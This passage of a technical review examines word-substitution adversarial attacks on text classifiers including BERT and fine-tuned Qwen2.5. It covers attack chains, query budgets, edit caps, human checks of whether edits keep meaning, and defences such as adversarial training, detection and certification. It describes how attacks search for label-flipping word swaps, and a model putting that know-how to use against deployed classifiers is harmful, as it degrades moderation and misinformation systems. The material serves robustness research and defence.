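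Chen and colleagues searched for good chains by running them against BERT on 100 MR sentences. They used a genetic algorithm, NSGA-II, to look for chains with a high success rate and a low average perturbation rate. It made new chains by combining the start of one chain with attacks from another to fill the remaining places, and sometimes swapped or replaced an attack. With 30 chains per generation and ten generations, the search could take over 300 evaluations, though only 210 chains exist. Testing them all would have been simpler and would have given the exact front for those sentences.

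The search ended with a front of 11 chains. A method called TOPSIS then picked a compromise. It puts both measures on a common scale and marks two points, an ideal that combines the best success rate and the lowest perturbation rate on the front, and an anti-ideal that combines the worst of each. It chooses the chain with the highest value of

closeness = distance to anti-ideal / (distance to ideal + distance to anti-ideal)

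Suppose the front has three chains, with success rates of 50%, 47% and 35% and perturbation rates of 6%, 5% and 4%. Rescaling each measure so that its worst value is 0 and its best is 1 puts the chains at (1, 0), (0.8, 0.5) and (0, 1). The first and last chains are each as far from the ideal, (1, 1), as from the anti-ideal, (0, 0), so their closeness is 0.5. The middle chain is 0.54 from the ideal and 0.94 from the anti-ideal, so its closeness is 0.64 and it ranks first under TOPSIS.

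This scaling contains a value judgement, even though it looks neutral. In the example, it gives 15 percentage points of success the same weight as two points of perturbation only because those are the ranges on the front. Adding or removing an extreme chain would change that ratio. Some of the 11 chains may also be on the front by luck, because with only 100 sentences, a success rate near 50% has a standard error of about five points.

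The chain TOPSIS chose runs HQA-Attack, then VIWHard, then TextHacker. Chen and colleagues used it unchanged on the other datasets and victims.

### What the OASIS curves and ablation add

Chen and colleagues also varied the edit cap from 3% to 12% for two victim models, DistilBERT and the fine-tuned Qwen2.5. On Yahoo, OASIS had the highest success rate under almost every cap. On SST-2, the attacks' success rates were closer, with OASIS at or near the top. Testing a range of caps gives better evidence than a single pair of numbers because it shows that OASIS's lead doesn't depend on a generous cap.

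The percentage caps affect the two datasets differently, though. An average Yahoo text has 151 words, so the caps allow between 4 and 18 changes. A 3% cap allows no changes in a text of fewer than 34 words, so it rules out attacks on nearly every SST-2 sentence. At the low end, the SST-2 curve therefore reflects sentence length more than how well the attacks work. Capping the number of changed words instead of the percentage would avoid this problem for short texts.

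In an ablation, Chen and colleagues removed parts of the method and attacked the fine-tuned Qwen2.5 again:

| Version | Success, Yahoo | Words changed, Yahoo | Success, SST-2 | Words changed, SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full OASIS | 56.5% | 4.4% | 42.0% | 6.8% |
| Search for success only | 27.3% | 3.4% | 40.8% | 6.8% |
| Random search | 28.1% | 3.3% | 41.2% | 6.7% |
| Random chains from the front | 38.8% | 3.8% | 37.1% | 7.2% |

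On Yahoo, the weaker versions changed fewer words. Chen and colleagues explain that these versions flip only the easy texts, which need few edits. The numbers fit this explanation. If the full version flipped the same 27.3% of texts with the same edits as the success-only version, its other successes changed about 5.3% of the words on average, or eight words per text instead of five. Ranking the versions by perturbation rate would therefore put the full method last. The pattern doesn't appear on SST-2.

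But the Yahoo figures are hard to reconcile with the rest of the study. HQA-Attack alone flipped the same victim's predictions on 55.8% of the Yahoo texts and changed only 2.4% of the words. It runs first in the OASIS chain, so the chain should keep those successes. The other two attacks raised the success rate by 0.7 points. Even if each extra success changed 10% of the words, the maximum allowed, the average would be 2.5%, well below the reported 4.4%. Another chain that starts with HQA-Attack succeeded only 49.5% of the time, less often than HQA-Attack alone.

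HQA-Attack may have had fewer queries inside a chain than alone, and so fewer chances to repair its edits. This could also explain the result of the success-only version, which runs VIWHard first and might leave HQA-Attack little of the query budget. The ablation therefore illustrates survivorship bias well but is weak proof of it, and TextFooler's rising averages are clearer evidence.

### One attack, 97% and 6%

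LeapAttack's results against BERT, which differed widely between two 2026 studies on MR, differ even more on Yelp. Guo and colleagues report a success rate of 97.1% with 23.0% of the words changed, and Liang and colleagues report 6.1% with 2.6% changed. In an average review, that is about 35 edits in the first case and three or four in the second. Adding DistilBERT, a similar victim, makes it possible to trace the difference:

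| Source | Victim | Queries | Edit cap | Success | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | BERT | 200 | None stated | 97.1% | 23.0% |
| Guo and colleagues | BERT | 600 | None stated | 99.6% | 12.6% |
| Liang and colleagues | BERT | 100 | About 10% | 6.1% | 2.6% |
| Liang and colleagues | DistilBERT | 100 | About 10% | 7.6% | 2.6% |
| Chen and colleagues | DistilBERT | 1,000 | 10% | 52.0% | 4.3% |

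Without a cap on edits, the number of queries hardly affects LeapAttack's success rate, because its random first stage nearly always flips the label of a long review. Raising the query limit from 200 to 600 added only 2.5 percentage points of success but nearly halved the number of edits.

With a cap on edits, the same repairs determine whether the attack succeeds. In a 133-word review, a 10% cap allows 13 edits. If the label flips only after 40 random replacements, LeapAttack must then undo at least 27 of them. Each replacement and each restoration takes one query, so the attack needs 67 queries even if every restoration works. A budget of 100 queries leaves only 33 for failed attempts. With 1,000 queries, LeapAttack can finish the repairs on many more reviews, which fits the rise from 7.6% to 52.0% against DistilBERT.

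The cap and the query budget therefore can't be judged separately. Liang and colleagues describe the cap as part of their own attack, PivotAttack, and don't say whether it applied to the older attacks, but such low averages suggest it did. The two DistilBERT results are safer to compare, because two of the researchers worked on both studies.

### Does choosing the best word at each step give the best result under a cap?

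A success rate under a cap on edits measures how well one attack's search works. A better search might change the classifier's prediction on more texts with the same number of edits, so a low rate doesn't prove that the classifier is robust. Lei, Wu and colleagues (2019) asked how much a greedy search can miss in *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification*.

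Let f(S) be the highest score for a chosen wrong label that the attacker can reach by replacing only words at the positions in S. Adding a position never lowers f, because the attacker can leave that word alone. The function is submodular if each position helps less when more positions are already available:

f(X ∪ {i}) − f(X) ≥ f(Y ∪ {i}) − f(Y) whenever Y contains all of X and i is not in Y

Suppose the cap is m words. Let the gap be the difference between the best possible score and the score the greedy search has reached so far. Adding all m positions from the best solution would close the gap. Because returns diminish, at least one of those positions must close 1/m of it on its own, and the greedy search picks a position at least as good. Each step therefore leaves at most (1 − 1/m) of the gap, and after m steps

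remaining gap ≤ (1 − 1/m)^m × original gap < original gap / e

The greedy search therefore always achieves at least 75% of the best possible gain with a cap of two words, 70% with a cap of three, and 1 − 1/e (about 63%) with any cap.

Lei and colleagues proved that f is submodular for two kinds of classifier, under strict conditions. The first is a convolutional network without dropout (randomly switching off units) or a final softmax layer. Its windows must not overlap, its last-layer weights must not be negative, and the attacker may use only replacements that don't lower any filter's response. The second is a recurrent network whose memory is a single number. Its recurrent and output weights must be positive, and its activation function must rise at a decreasing rate.

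The classifiers in robustness tests don't meet these conditions. WordCNN's windows overlap, WordLSTM's memory has 150 units in each direction, and the proofs don't cover BERT. Edits also don't have diminishing returns in sentences such as "a great cast and a wonderful script", where either adjective may be enough to keep the label. Replacing just one may barely change the classifier's score, so a greedy search is unlikely to start with either.

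Even where the guarantee holds, it covers how much the score rises, not whether the label flips. If the score has to rise by 9 points to flip the label and the best pair of edits raises it by 10, a greedy search may raise it by only 7.5 with two edits and fail. The result helps explain why greedy attacks often do well, but it doesn't show that other attacks couldn't succeed more often.

Lei and colleagues also tested their word-level attacks on a convolutional network under two caps on edits. With greedy search guided by scores, raising the cap from 5% to 20% increased the success rate from 12.7% to 45.0% on Yelp and from 5.1% to 24.9% on a set of emails, but only from 26.2% to 28.4% on news articles. A white-box version, which used gradients to pick five words at a time and then tried their combinations, did better under both caps, reaching 20.7% and 55.9% on Yelp. Part of its lead may come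 from dropout, some of which stayed on in the classifier during the tests and added random noise that could hide the effect of a single replacement.

### How many texts need only one edit?

Some work has looked specifically at success with a single edit, the first point on the curve. In *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack*, Fazla, Krauter and colleagues (2025) extended a score-based attack that uses beam search and replacements from a masked language model. Their version can also delete words, or skip a word if changing it doesn't help. They tested it on five tasks, including propaganda and rumour detection, against a recurrent network, BERT and a RoBERTa model trained on attacked texts.

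The attack succeeded on 97.2% of the texts, giving 6,503 adversarial examples. Fazla and colleagues write that the majority needed only one replaced word, but the share seems smaller judging by their own counts. They analysed 2,130 single-word substitutions and state that these were 90.48% of all such substitutions. The total would then be about 2,354, or 36% of all successes. One edit is the most common number, but probably not enough for most texts, unless single deletions account for enough of the other successes.

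Their breakdown by victim shows that a success rate with no cap on edits can hide differences in how many edits the attack needs. On propaganda, the attack flipped 97% of predictions for both the recurrent network and RoBERTa, so that rate alone shows no benefit from RoBERTa's extra training. But across the five tasks, the recurrent network had the most successes with one to three edits and RoBERTa the fewest, and the order reversed from four edits up. The extra training made the attack need more edits, which only a curve of success against number of edits would show.

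The attack also needed many more queries, averaging 10,287 per propaganda text against RoBERTa and 593 against the recurrent network. Making few edits doesn't guarantee that a text keeps its original meaning. When people judged a sample of the attack's fact-checking texts, they found that only 7% did.

Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues (2024), in *Single Word Change is All You Need*, counted one-word successes for three older attacks on BERT. Multiplying each attack's success rate by its share of one-word successes gives its success rate with a cap of one word:

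| Attack | Success, MR | Share with one edit | Success with a one-word cap | Success, AG News | Share with one edit | Success with a one-word cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 72.4% | 49.2% | 35.6% | 65.2% | 17.0% | 11.1% |
| BAE | 41.3% | 66.6% | 27.5% | 19.3% | 35.8% | 6.9% |
| CLARE | 90.0% | 66.2% | 59.6% | 84.4% | 38.6% | 32.6% |

TextFooler flipped more texts with one edit than BAE did on both datasets, although one-edit flips made up a larger share of BAE's successes. That share makes BAE look more efficient, but it is high because BAE failed on so many texts that needed more edits. Unlike attack B in the ten-text example, BAE doesn't lead even when only one edit is allowed.

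Xu and colleagues then built an attack that never changes more than one word. For each word w in the classifier's vocabulary, they define

κ(w) = the share of correctly classified texts whose label flips when w replaces some word in the text

The classifier's robustness to one-word changes, ρ, is 1 minus the average of κ over the vocabulary. Computing κ exactly would mean trying about 30,000 words at every position in every text. The estimation method instead uses gradients to predict which replacements are most likely to flip the label, tests those first, and stops after a long run of failures. This can miss some flips, so it may underestimate κ and overestimate ρ.

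The attack, SP-Attack, tries each of the 50 words with the highest κ at every position, which gives 1,000 possible versions of a 20-word text. It collects up to 50 versions that flip the label and keeps the one with the best combination of similarity and fluency. It succeeded on 93.5% of MR texts and 82.7% of AG News texts, far above the older attacks' success rates when they changed one word.

This comparison is uneven for two reasons. SP-Attack's preparation needs the classifier's gradients, so an outsider would need help from someone with access to the model. Its replacements also don't have to be synonyms. Xu and colleagues found that 95% of the words in the vocabulary could each flip at least 6.5% of the texts, which suggests that a flip with one arbitrary word is easy to find. A one-word cap is therefore a strict limit only if the allowed replacements are also tightly restricted.

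### What a comparable report must state

For another researcher to compare two attacks, a report has to give:

- the victim classifier, its original accuracy, and how many correctly classified texts the attack tried
- the success rate under several caps, in words for short texts and as a percentage for long ones, with every failure kept in the denominator
- whether the attack knew the cap while it was searching, or the researchers applied it afterwards
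- the query budget per text, whether it includes the queries that produced the first flip, and how many queries went on failures
- which texts each average covers
- the source of the replacement words and any similarity threshold, including whether a rejected text counts as a failure.

Researchers could publish most of this in one file, with a line for each text giving its length, whether its label flipped, and the number of edits and queries. Anyone could then draw the curve, for any cap, for an attack that stops at its first flip. For attacks that keep repairing the text after the first flip, the file would also need the lowest number of edits reached after each query, because that number depends on when the attack stops.

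## How large is each edit, and does the text keep its meaning?

In the invented 14-word review "The waiter quickly brought us a big bowl of soup and it was delicious", changing "delicious" to "disgusting" gives a perturbation rate of 7% and reverses the opinion. Changing "waiter", "quickly", "big", "bowl" and "soup" to "server", "rapidly", "large", "dish" and "broth" gives a rate of 36% but keeps the opinion intact. A 10% edit cap would allow the reversal and exclude the paraphrase, so a count of edits must be accompanied by some measure of their size.

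### What the automatic measures miss

Researchers mostly use four automatic measures: the distance between word vectors, the similarity score, perplexity and the number of added grammar errors. Only the distance between word vectors reliably catches a substitution involving "disgusting".

Counter-fitted vectors push opposites apart. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (Chiang and Lee, 2022) tested how well the cosine between two such vectors separates true synonyms from other kinds of word, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The cosine scored 0.98 against opposites, but only 0.63 against synonyms of the wrong sense, such as "urge" for "recommend" in "I highly recommend it". It scored 0.43 against other forms of the same word, such as "recommends", because these often lie closer to the original than a synonym does.

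Attacks often replace a word with a synonym for the wrong sense. PWWS, for example, doesn't check which sense of a word the text uses. Of 26,600 words it replaced in AG News items, 20% got a synonym for the right sense and 75% got one for the wrong sense. These shares are rough because a program estimated the sense of each word.

The similarity score barely distinguishes opposites from synonyms. When Chiang and Lee replaced up to ten words per text, the score fell about as much with synonyms as with opposites. *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (Morris, 2020) gives an example in which "please" becomes "displease", "love" becomes "hate" and "young" becomes "old" in one sentence of a film review, and the score is still 0.92.

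If an attack uses this score as a filter and the classifier changes its label after such an edit, the error may lie in the encoder rather than the classifier. Morris measured how often this could happen by attacking the encoder directly, replacing three words with their opposites while keeping the score high. Attacks on classifiers succeeded more than twice as often, so Morris infers that most adversarial examples may be real classifier errors. The comparison is weak evidence because many words have no listed opposite, which limits the attack on the encoder.

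In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) found that TextFooler compares each new version of a text with the previous version, so many small changes can take the text far from the original. When they compared every version with the original and kept the same similarity threshold, TextFooler's success rate against BERT fell from 85.0% to 25.0% on AG News and from 90.5% to 49.2% on short Yelp reviews.

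Perplexity, which LBA uses as a measure of fluency, has the formula

perplexity = e^(−(1/n) × Σ ln P(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁))

where P is the probability a language model gives each word after reading the ones before it. "Disgusting" is an ordinary word to find after "it was", so the perplexity would hardly change. A rare but accurate synonym could raise it more.

"Disgusting" adds no grammar error either, but other edits do, and grammar checkers miss many of them. Chiang and Lee added an average of 4.37 wrong verb forms to each of 1,039 correct AG News items. LanguageTool, the checker most of these studies use, reported 0.97 errors per item.

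### What people notice

People can notice when an edit reverses a text's meaning, but their answers depend on what they are asked. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* warns that people tend to call two texts "similar" when they share most of their words, whatever the words mean. In a trial by Hauser and colleagues, many workers agreed that replacing "good" with "bad" preserves a sentence's meaning. The researchers then added a warning that fitting the same context was not enough.

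The largest human study asked a simpler question: is this text positive or negative? Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, recruited 378 people to judge reviews of up to 50 words, which nine attacks had edited to fool DistilBERT. People chose the original label for 88.8% of unedited texts and 71.9% of edited ones. The results for seven of the attacks differ widely:

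| Attack | Source of replacements | People chose the original label |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | Counter-fitted vectors | 85.9% |
| Genetic, faster version | Counter-fitted vectors | 84.2% |
| PWWS | WordNet | 74.8% |
| BERT-Attack | Masked language model | 71.1% |
| Particle swarm | HowNet | 63.5% |
| BAE | Masked language model | 55.4% |
| CLARE | Masked language model | 55.4% |

With two labels, 55% is little better than guessing. The order makes sense given how the attacks search. A masked language model includes a few antonyms among its candidates, and an attack keeps any word that flips the label, which antonyms are very likely to do. If the filter lets even a few antonyms through, a large share of the successful attacks can therefore be ones that changed the text's meaning.

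Replacing more words did not measurably affect whether people chose the original label, but it made texts less clear and more suspicious. Overall, people thought a computer had altered 60.3% of the edited texts and 21.4% of the unedited ones. Capping the number of edits may therefore make texts look more natural without doing much to keep their labels correct.

People also said that the attacks had added grammar errors to 40.6% of the texts, while LanguageTool found errors in 17.7%. Dyrmishi and colleagues report that people were less suspicious of texts with grammar errors, but they may have read the answers the wrong way round. Their question was whether the text respected grammar rules, so "yes" meant that it had no errors. Reversed answers would explain this odd result, and also why BERT-Attack seemed to have the fewest errors when people saw its texts alone and the most when they saw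 the originals too.

### Stricter thresholds for TextFooler

The 2020 re-evaluation used human judgements to decide how similar an edited text must be to the original. Workers rated from 1 to 5 how strongly they agreed that the changes preserved the original meaning. TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28, close to "not sure", and the genetic attack's averaged 2.70. The researchers set 4, "agree", as the standard.

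They then looked for thresholds that would meet it. Based on people's ratings of word pairs, they required a cosine similarity of at least 0.90 between word vectors, up from 0.5 in the version of TextFooler they tested. Keeping that threshold fixed, they generated texts at five sentence-similarity thresholds from 0.95 to 0.99 and had people rate 100 texts at each. They chose 0.98, using a BERT-based encoder. They also rejected any edit that added an error according to LanguageTool.

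| Dataset | Meaning rating, before | Meaning rating, after | Success, before | Success, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| MR | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |

The word-vector threshold reduced attack success the most. Without it, success on MR rose back to 52.9%, compared with 28.7% without the sentence threshold and 11.6% without the grammar check. People also found the new texts harder to spot. They could tell edited MR sentences from originals 58.8% of the time, down from 69.2%, where 50% is chance.

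The fall in success overstates how many of TextFooler's original edits were invalid, because strict thresholds also reject valid ones. Hauser and colleagues note that people accepted some replacements with much lower scores. In one MR example, TextFooler changed "a passable date film" to "a presentable date film", which seems a fair substitute, but the stricter attack failed on that sentence.

The thresholds also favour edits that only change a word's ending, because other forms of a word score higher than its synonyms. Many of the surviving edits are of this kind, and LanguageTool often misses the resulting error. One changed "Skip the film" to "Skip the films" and flipped BERT's label from negative to positive. A reader would hardly notice the change, so this is a real mistake by the classifier, though it has little to do with synonyms.

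### The case that BERT is robust

Hauser and colleagues argued that almost none of the successful attacks on BERT are valid. For each of four attacks, they collected 100 word pairs and another 100 replacements shown in a short context. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that each replacement preserved the meaning. The researchers accepted a replacement if its average rating was above 5 ("somewhat agree").

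| Attack | Accepted as a word pair | Accepted in context |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 22% | 24% |
| PWWS | 21% | 13% |
| BERT-Attack | 4% | 7% |
| BAE | 0% | 3% |

PWWS did worse in context, as one would expect if its synonyms often have the wrong sense.

To get from replacements to whole texts, Hauser and colleagues called an attack valid only if every replacement in it was acceptable. If people accept a share s of replacements, and p(i) is the share of successful attacks with i replacements, then

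valid share = Σ p(i) × sⁱ

For TextFooler, s = 0.24, so an attack has a 24% chance of being valid with one edit, 5.8% with two and 1.4% with three. Averaging over the number of edits gives about 4% for TextFooler and 1% for BAE, hence the conclusion that 96–99% of successful attacks are invalid.

That 4% is so far from the 85.9% of TextFooler's texts that kept their label in Dyrmishi and colleagues' study because the two figures measure different things. Changing "soup" to "bread" in the restaurant review would fail Hauser and colleagues' test, but the review would still be positive, and a classifier that then called it negative would be wrong. Their result is good evidence that these attacks rarely use real synonyms, but much weaker evidence that BERT is robust.

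Their remedy has two steps. During training, they find the most important words in each text, up to 40% of the total, and add a copy of the text with those words replaced by neighbours in the counter-fitted space, favouring distant ones. To classify a text, the system makes eight versions with 40% of the words (excluding stop words) replaced at random, adds up BERT's scores for each label and picks the label with the highest total. The training step alone cut TextFooler's success on AG News from 85.0% to 52.4%, and both steps together cut it to 3.9%. Accuracy on unedited texts fell by less than a point.

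The 3.9% figure is probably too optimistic, because the researchers ran the attack against BERT without the second step and then checked which of the resulting texts still fooled the full system.

### Can people write better substitutions?

In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021), Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues tested whether people choose better replacement words than automatic attacks do. They asked 43 crowdworkers to fool a RoBERTa classifier on IMDB reviews by replacing single words while keeping the meaning and grammar. The workers saw the classifier's confidence after each round, with the most influential words highlighted. Other people then rated the sentiment and naturalness of the edited reviews.

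| Attacker | Success | Flipped reviews that kept their sentiment | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 48.8% | 58% | 11 |
| BAE | 43.0% | 82% | 293 |
| Genetic, faster version | 38.2% | 86% | 3,558 |
| TextFooler | 99.4% | 93% | 515 |
| Particle swarm | 100% | 82% | 140,956 |

The query counts cover only the flips in which the text kept its sentiment. Among those, no automatic attack's edits were less natural than people's by a statistically significant margin.

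People kept the sentiment least often, even though they changed only 7.5% of the words, close to TextFooler's 8.4%. Perhaps the easiest way for a person to raise the classifier's confidence in "positive" is to make the review more positive. Multiplying the first two columns gives a valid success rate of about 28% for people and 92% for TextFooler. These rates are approximate because the researchers left out texts whose average sentiment rating was exactly neutral.

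People made far fewer attempts, but the count of 11 excludes the queries used to highlight influential words. Highlighting takes one query per word, or about 215 for an average IMDB review. With those included, people would use about as many queries as BAE, though still far fewer than the genetic and particle swarm attacks. They also took an average of 111 minutes for four reviews.

### LBA's checks in 2026

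More recent attacks have the same problem. Guo and colleagues checked the texts that LBA and four other label-only attacks produced against BERT. GPT-4o labelled texts made with the smallest query budget, and ten volunteers labelled texts made with the middle budget, 50 per attack on each dataset. The table gives the share of texts that received the original label.

| Attack | GPT-4o, MR | Volunteers, MR | GPT-4o, IMDB | Volunteers, IMDB |
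|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLA | 60.6% | 62.8% | 61.0% | 64.4% |
| TextHoaxer | 66.1% | 66.0% | 88.8% | 88.6% |
| LeapAttack | 65.5% | 67.5% | 88.9% | 86.9% |
| HQA-Attack | 62.4% | 65.2% | 89.3% | 88.3% |
| LBA | 66.2% | 70.4% | 91.9% | 90.6% |
| Unedited text | 91.5% | – | 93.3% | – |

On MR, with the smallest budget, LBA changed a third fewer words than TextHoaxer (14.0% of words, compared with 21.6% for TextHoaxer), but GPT-4o's agreement was practically the same for both. This fits Dyrmishi and colleagues' finding that the number of edits hardly affects whether a text keeps its label. LBA did better with the volunteers, but its lead over HLA was about four sentences out of 50. Guo and colleagues didn't have the volunteers label unedited texts, so some of the disagreement may come from reviews that were already ambiguous before the edits.

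IMDB reviews kept their labels much better, probably because a long review states its opinion more than once. HLA was an exception, and the number of edits doesn't explain why. With the smallest budget, HLA changed 22.9% of the words and LeapAttack changed 19.9%, but GPT-4o agreed with the original label 28 percentage points less often for HLA.

### What this does to a success rate

On MR, all five attacks share a headline success rate of 90.7% with the smallest budget. How much of it survives depends on what GPT-4o does with an invalid text. Let v be the share of flipped texts that really kept their label, a the chance that GPT-4o gives the original label to such a text, and b the chance that it does so for the others. Then

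agreement = v × a + (1 − v) × b

We assume that the dataset's labels are correct, that the checked texts are typical of all the successes, and that a is 91.5%, the same as for unedited sentences. If an invalid edit reverses the opinion, GPT-4o should give the original label only by mistake, so b is about 8.5%. If the edit makes the text too unclear to judge, GPT-4o should match the original label only by chance, so b is 50%.

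| Assumption | Valid success, LBA | Valid success, HLA |
|---|---|---|
| Every edit is valid | 91% | 91% |
| Invalid edits reverse the opinion | 63% | 57% |
| Invalid edits leave GPT-4o guessing | 35% | 23% |

The true rate probably lies between the last two rows, since attacks produce both kinds of text. GPT-4o rated only 38% of LBA's MR texts and 28% of HLA's as fully understandable, which suggests that muddled text is common, though there is no figure for unedited sentences. The table's estimates also ignore edit caps, which would lower the rates further.

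The correction is much smaller for news topics. On AG News, GPT-4o chose the original label for 87.4% of LBA's texts and 89.4% of unedited ones, so the correction barely changes LBA's 78.0% success rate. But GPT-4o rated only 15.5% of LBA's texts as fully understandable, so a news item can be garbled and still have a recognisable topic.

### Do invalid edits still reveal a weakness?

One could reply that an edit can show a weakness in the classifier even if it changes the text's meaning. If one odd word outweighs the rest of a review, the classifier relies too heavily on single words, whether or not the new word is a synonym of the word it replaced.

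An example from Mozes and colleagues' study supports this. TextFooler changed "dullest" to "neatest" in a review calling a film "one of the dullest movies", and the classifier's label became positive. The replacement reverses the meaning of that phrase, but the rest of the review was plainly negative, and readers gave the whole review the lowest possible sentiment rating.

Hauser and colleagues' word counts suggest how this happens. On AG News, the words TextFooler replaced appeared a median of 736 times in the training data, while their replacements appeared a median of 18 times. Of the original words, 67% had their highest relative frequency in the correct class, compared with only 25% of the replacements. The attack seems to exploit associations between rare words and particular topics, much as one could fool a classifier that ignores word order.

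A changed prediction is evidence that the classifier relies too much on a word only if the edit leaves the correct label the same. If a one-sentence review goes from "great" to "terrible", the classifier should rely on that word and change its answer. Researchers therefore still have to check the label, even if they don't require the replacements to be synonyms.

Such flips also don't show how often the weakness would matter in ordinary use. Hauser and colleagues also applied their random replacements to a BERT model without the special training. They made eight versions of each text, replacing 40% of the eligible words in each, and added up the model's scores. The model still classified 87.9% of AG News items and 94.5% of Yelp reviews correctly. Most odd words evidently do little harm on their own, and the attacks succeed by searching for the few that do more.

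## What protection can defences give against a set number of edits?

A platform may want to be sure that nobody can change a review's label by replacing two of its words. Training the classifier on edited texts makes such a change harder but doesn't rule it out. A detector can flag texts that look edited, though it will also flag some unedited ones. Certification can rule the change out by proving that no permitted set of replacements alters the label, but this works only for some texts and usually only for replacements from a fixed list of synonyms.

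### Training on edited texts

The simplest defence adds edited texts with their correct labels to the training data, as RoChBert does in Chinese, but there are too many possible edits to train on them all. Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, allowed up to eight substitutes per word, which gave the median IMDB review 10^31 possible versions. Training a convolutional network on four randomly edited copies of each review raised its accuracy under the genetic attack from 7.9% to 35.2%, but they could prove only 0.3% of the reviews safe from every combination of substitutes.

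Randomly edited copies rarely contain the edits an attack would choose. Adversarial training searches for damaging edits while the classifier is learning. Meng, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning with Adversarial Perturbations for Defending Word Substitution-based Attacks*, explain that most word-substitution attacks are too slow for this, so earlier work trained on a limited set of texts edited in advance. Their attack uses gradients and edits many texts in parallel, so it can produce new examples for every batch.

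FreeLB, a faster method, shifts the word vectors slightly in the direction that most increases the classifier's error, rather than choosing words. *Searching for an Effective Defender* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2021) compared eleven defences, including the paper's own FreeLB++, which removes FreeLB's limit on how far the vectors may move. On AG News, FreeLB++ raised BERT's accuracy after TextFooler from 19.1% to 51.5%, the best result in the comparison, and slightly improved its accuracy on unedited texts. Against BERT-Attack, though, it reached only 41.8%, below the original FreeLB's 43.9%, so a defence's success against one attack doesn't guarantee success against another.

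### Detecting edited texts

*RTD-Guard* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) detects attacked texts using ELECTRA, a language model trained to spot words that another model has replaced. The detector masks the five tokens that ELECTRA rates most likely to be replacements, then queries the victim classifier with the original and masked versions. It flags the text if the victim's confidence changes by more than 0.3 (a squared change above 0.09). The idea is that an attack depends on a few carefully chosen words, so masking them undoes it, while an ordinary text should keep its label.

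Zhu and colleagues tested the detector on texts that four attacks had edited to fool BERT. When set to wrongly flag 10% of clean texts, the detector caught 96.3% to 100% of the attacked ones. It took 35 seconds for 2,444 news items, while a detector that deletes each word in turn took 384 seconds.

As with toxic comments, false alarms can outnumber the attacks caught when attacks are rare. If 100 of 10,000 texts are attacked, the detector would catch about 98 of them and wrongly flag 990 others. The attacks in the test targeted only BERT. An attacker who could also query the detector might search for edits that get past both. The test texts were fairly long, with a median of at least 44 words. In an eight-word sentence, masking five tokens would remove most of the meaning and probably cause more false alarms.

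### Bounding every combination of synonyms

Interval bound propagation, which Jia and colleagues adapted to word substitution, certifies a text without testing each version. It calculates a range that contains every output the permitted substitutions could produce:

1. For each word, find the lowest and highest value of every coordinate among the vectors of the word and its synonyms. These limits form a box around the vectors.
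2. Use the limits on one layer's values to calculate limits on the next layer's. In a weighted sum, the highest result combines the upper limits for positive weights with the lower limits for negative ones.
3. Check the worst end of the final range. If the correct label still wins there, no combination of synonyms can change it.

A toy classifier adds up one score per word and predicts "positive" if the total exceeds 0.5. In "The service was truly great", "great" scores 2.0 and its synonyms "tremendous" and "grand" score 1.4 and 0.9. "Truly" scores 0.3, and its synonyms "really" and "genuinely" score 0.1 and −0.2. The other words score zero and have no synonyms. The lowest possible total is 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7, so one calculation proves that the classifier labels all nine versions positive. The proof covers only these synonyms. If the attacker can also replace "truly" with "honestly", which scores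 −0.5, the lowest total drops to 0.4 and the proof fails.

In a real network, the box also contains vectors that belong to no word, so the range is too wide, and the excess can grow with each layer. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports that the bounds become too loose to use with BERT. Jia and colleagues kept them tight in smaller networks by penalising the worst-case error during training. They could then prove that a convolutional network would correctly classify 74.2% of IMDB reviews even if the attacker changed every word that had a substitute. The network's accuracy under the genetic attack was 75.0%, so the proven figure was close to the true one. But accuracy on unedited reviews fell from 89% to 81%.

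After this training, the genetic attack either flipped a label by changing a couple of words or failed altogether. Training on random copies didn't prevent flips that needed many edits.

### Voting over altered copies

Another kind of certificate needs only the classifier's outputs, so it works with BERT. The system classifies many randomly altered copies of a text, as Hauser and colleagues' defence does, and returns the most common label. *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]* (Zeng, Xu and colleagues, 2023) presents RanMASK, which masks random words. *SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) replaces words with random related ones.

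Let m be the winning label's lead over the runner-up, as a share of all votes, and let s be the largest share of votes that the attacker's edits could affect. Each affected vote may leave the winner and go to the runner-up, so the label is certain to survive if

m > 2s

For masking, suppose the text has h words, each copy keeps k of them, and the attacker changes d. A copy that hides all the changed words is the same as it would have been without the attack. The edits can therefore affect only the remaining share,

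s = 1 − C(h − d, k) / C(h, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b words from a.

In SAFER, s depends on how much the synonym sets of the original and substituted words overlap. If an attacker changes "great" to "grand", the system draws random replacements from the set for "grand" instead of the set for "great". If the two sets share 90% of their words, the change affects at most 10% of the copies. If the attacker changes d words, each with overlap q, the changes affect at most a share s = 1 − q^d of the copies.

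Suppose each masked copy of a 20-word review keeps four words, and the classifier labels 95% of the copies "positive" and 5% "negative". The lead is 90 percentage points, so the label is safe while s stays below half of that, 45%.

| Words changed | s, masking | s, SAFER with 90% overlap | s, SAFER with 60% overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 10% | 40% |
| 2 | 37% | 19% | 64% |
| 3 | 51% | 27% | 78% |
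| 4 | 62% | 34% | 87% |
| 5 | 72% | 41% | 92% |
| 6 | 79% | 47% | 95% |

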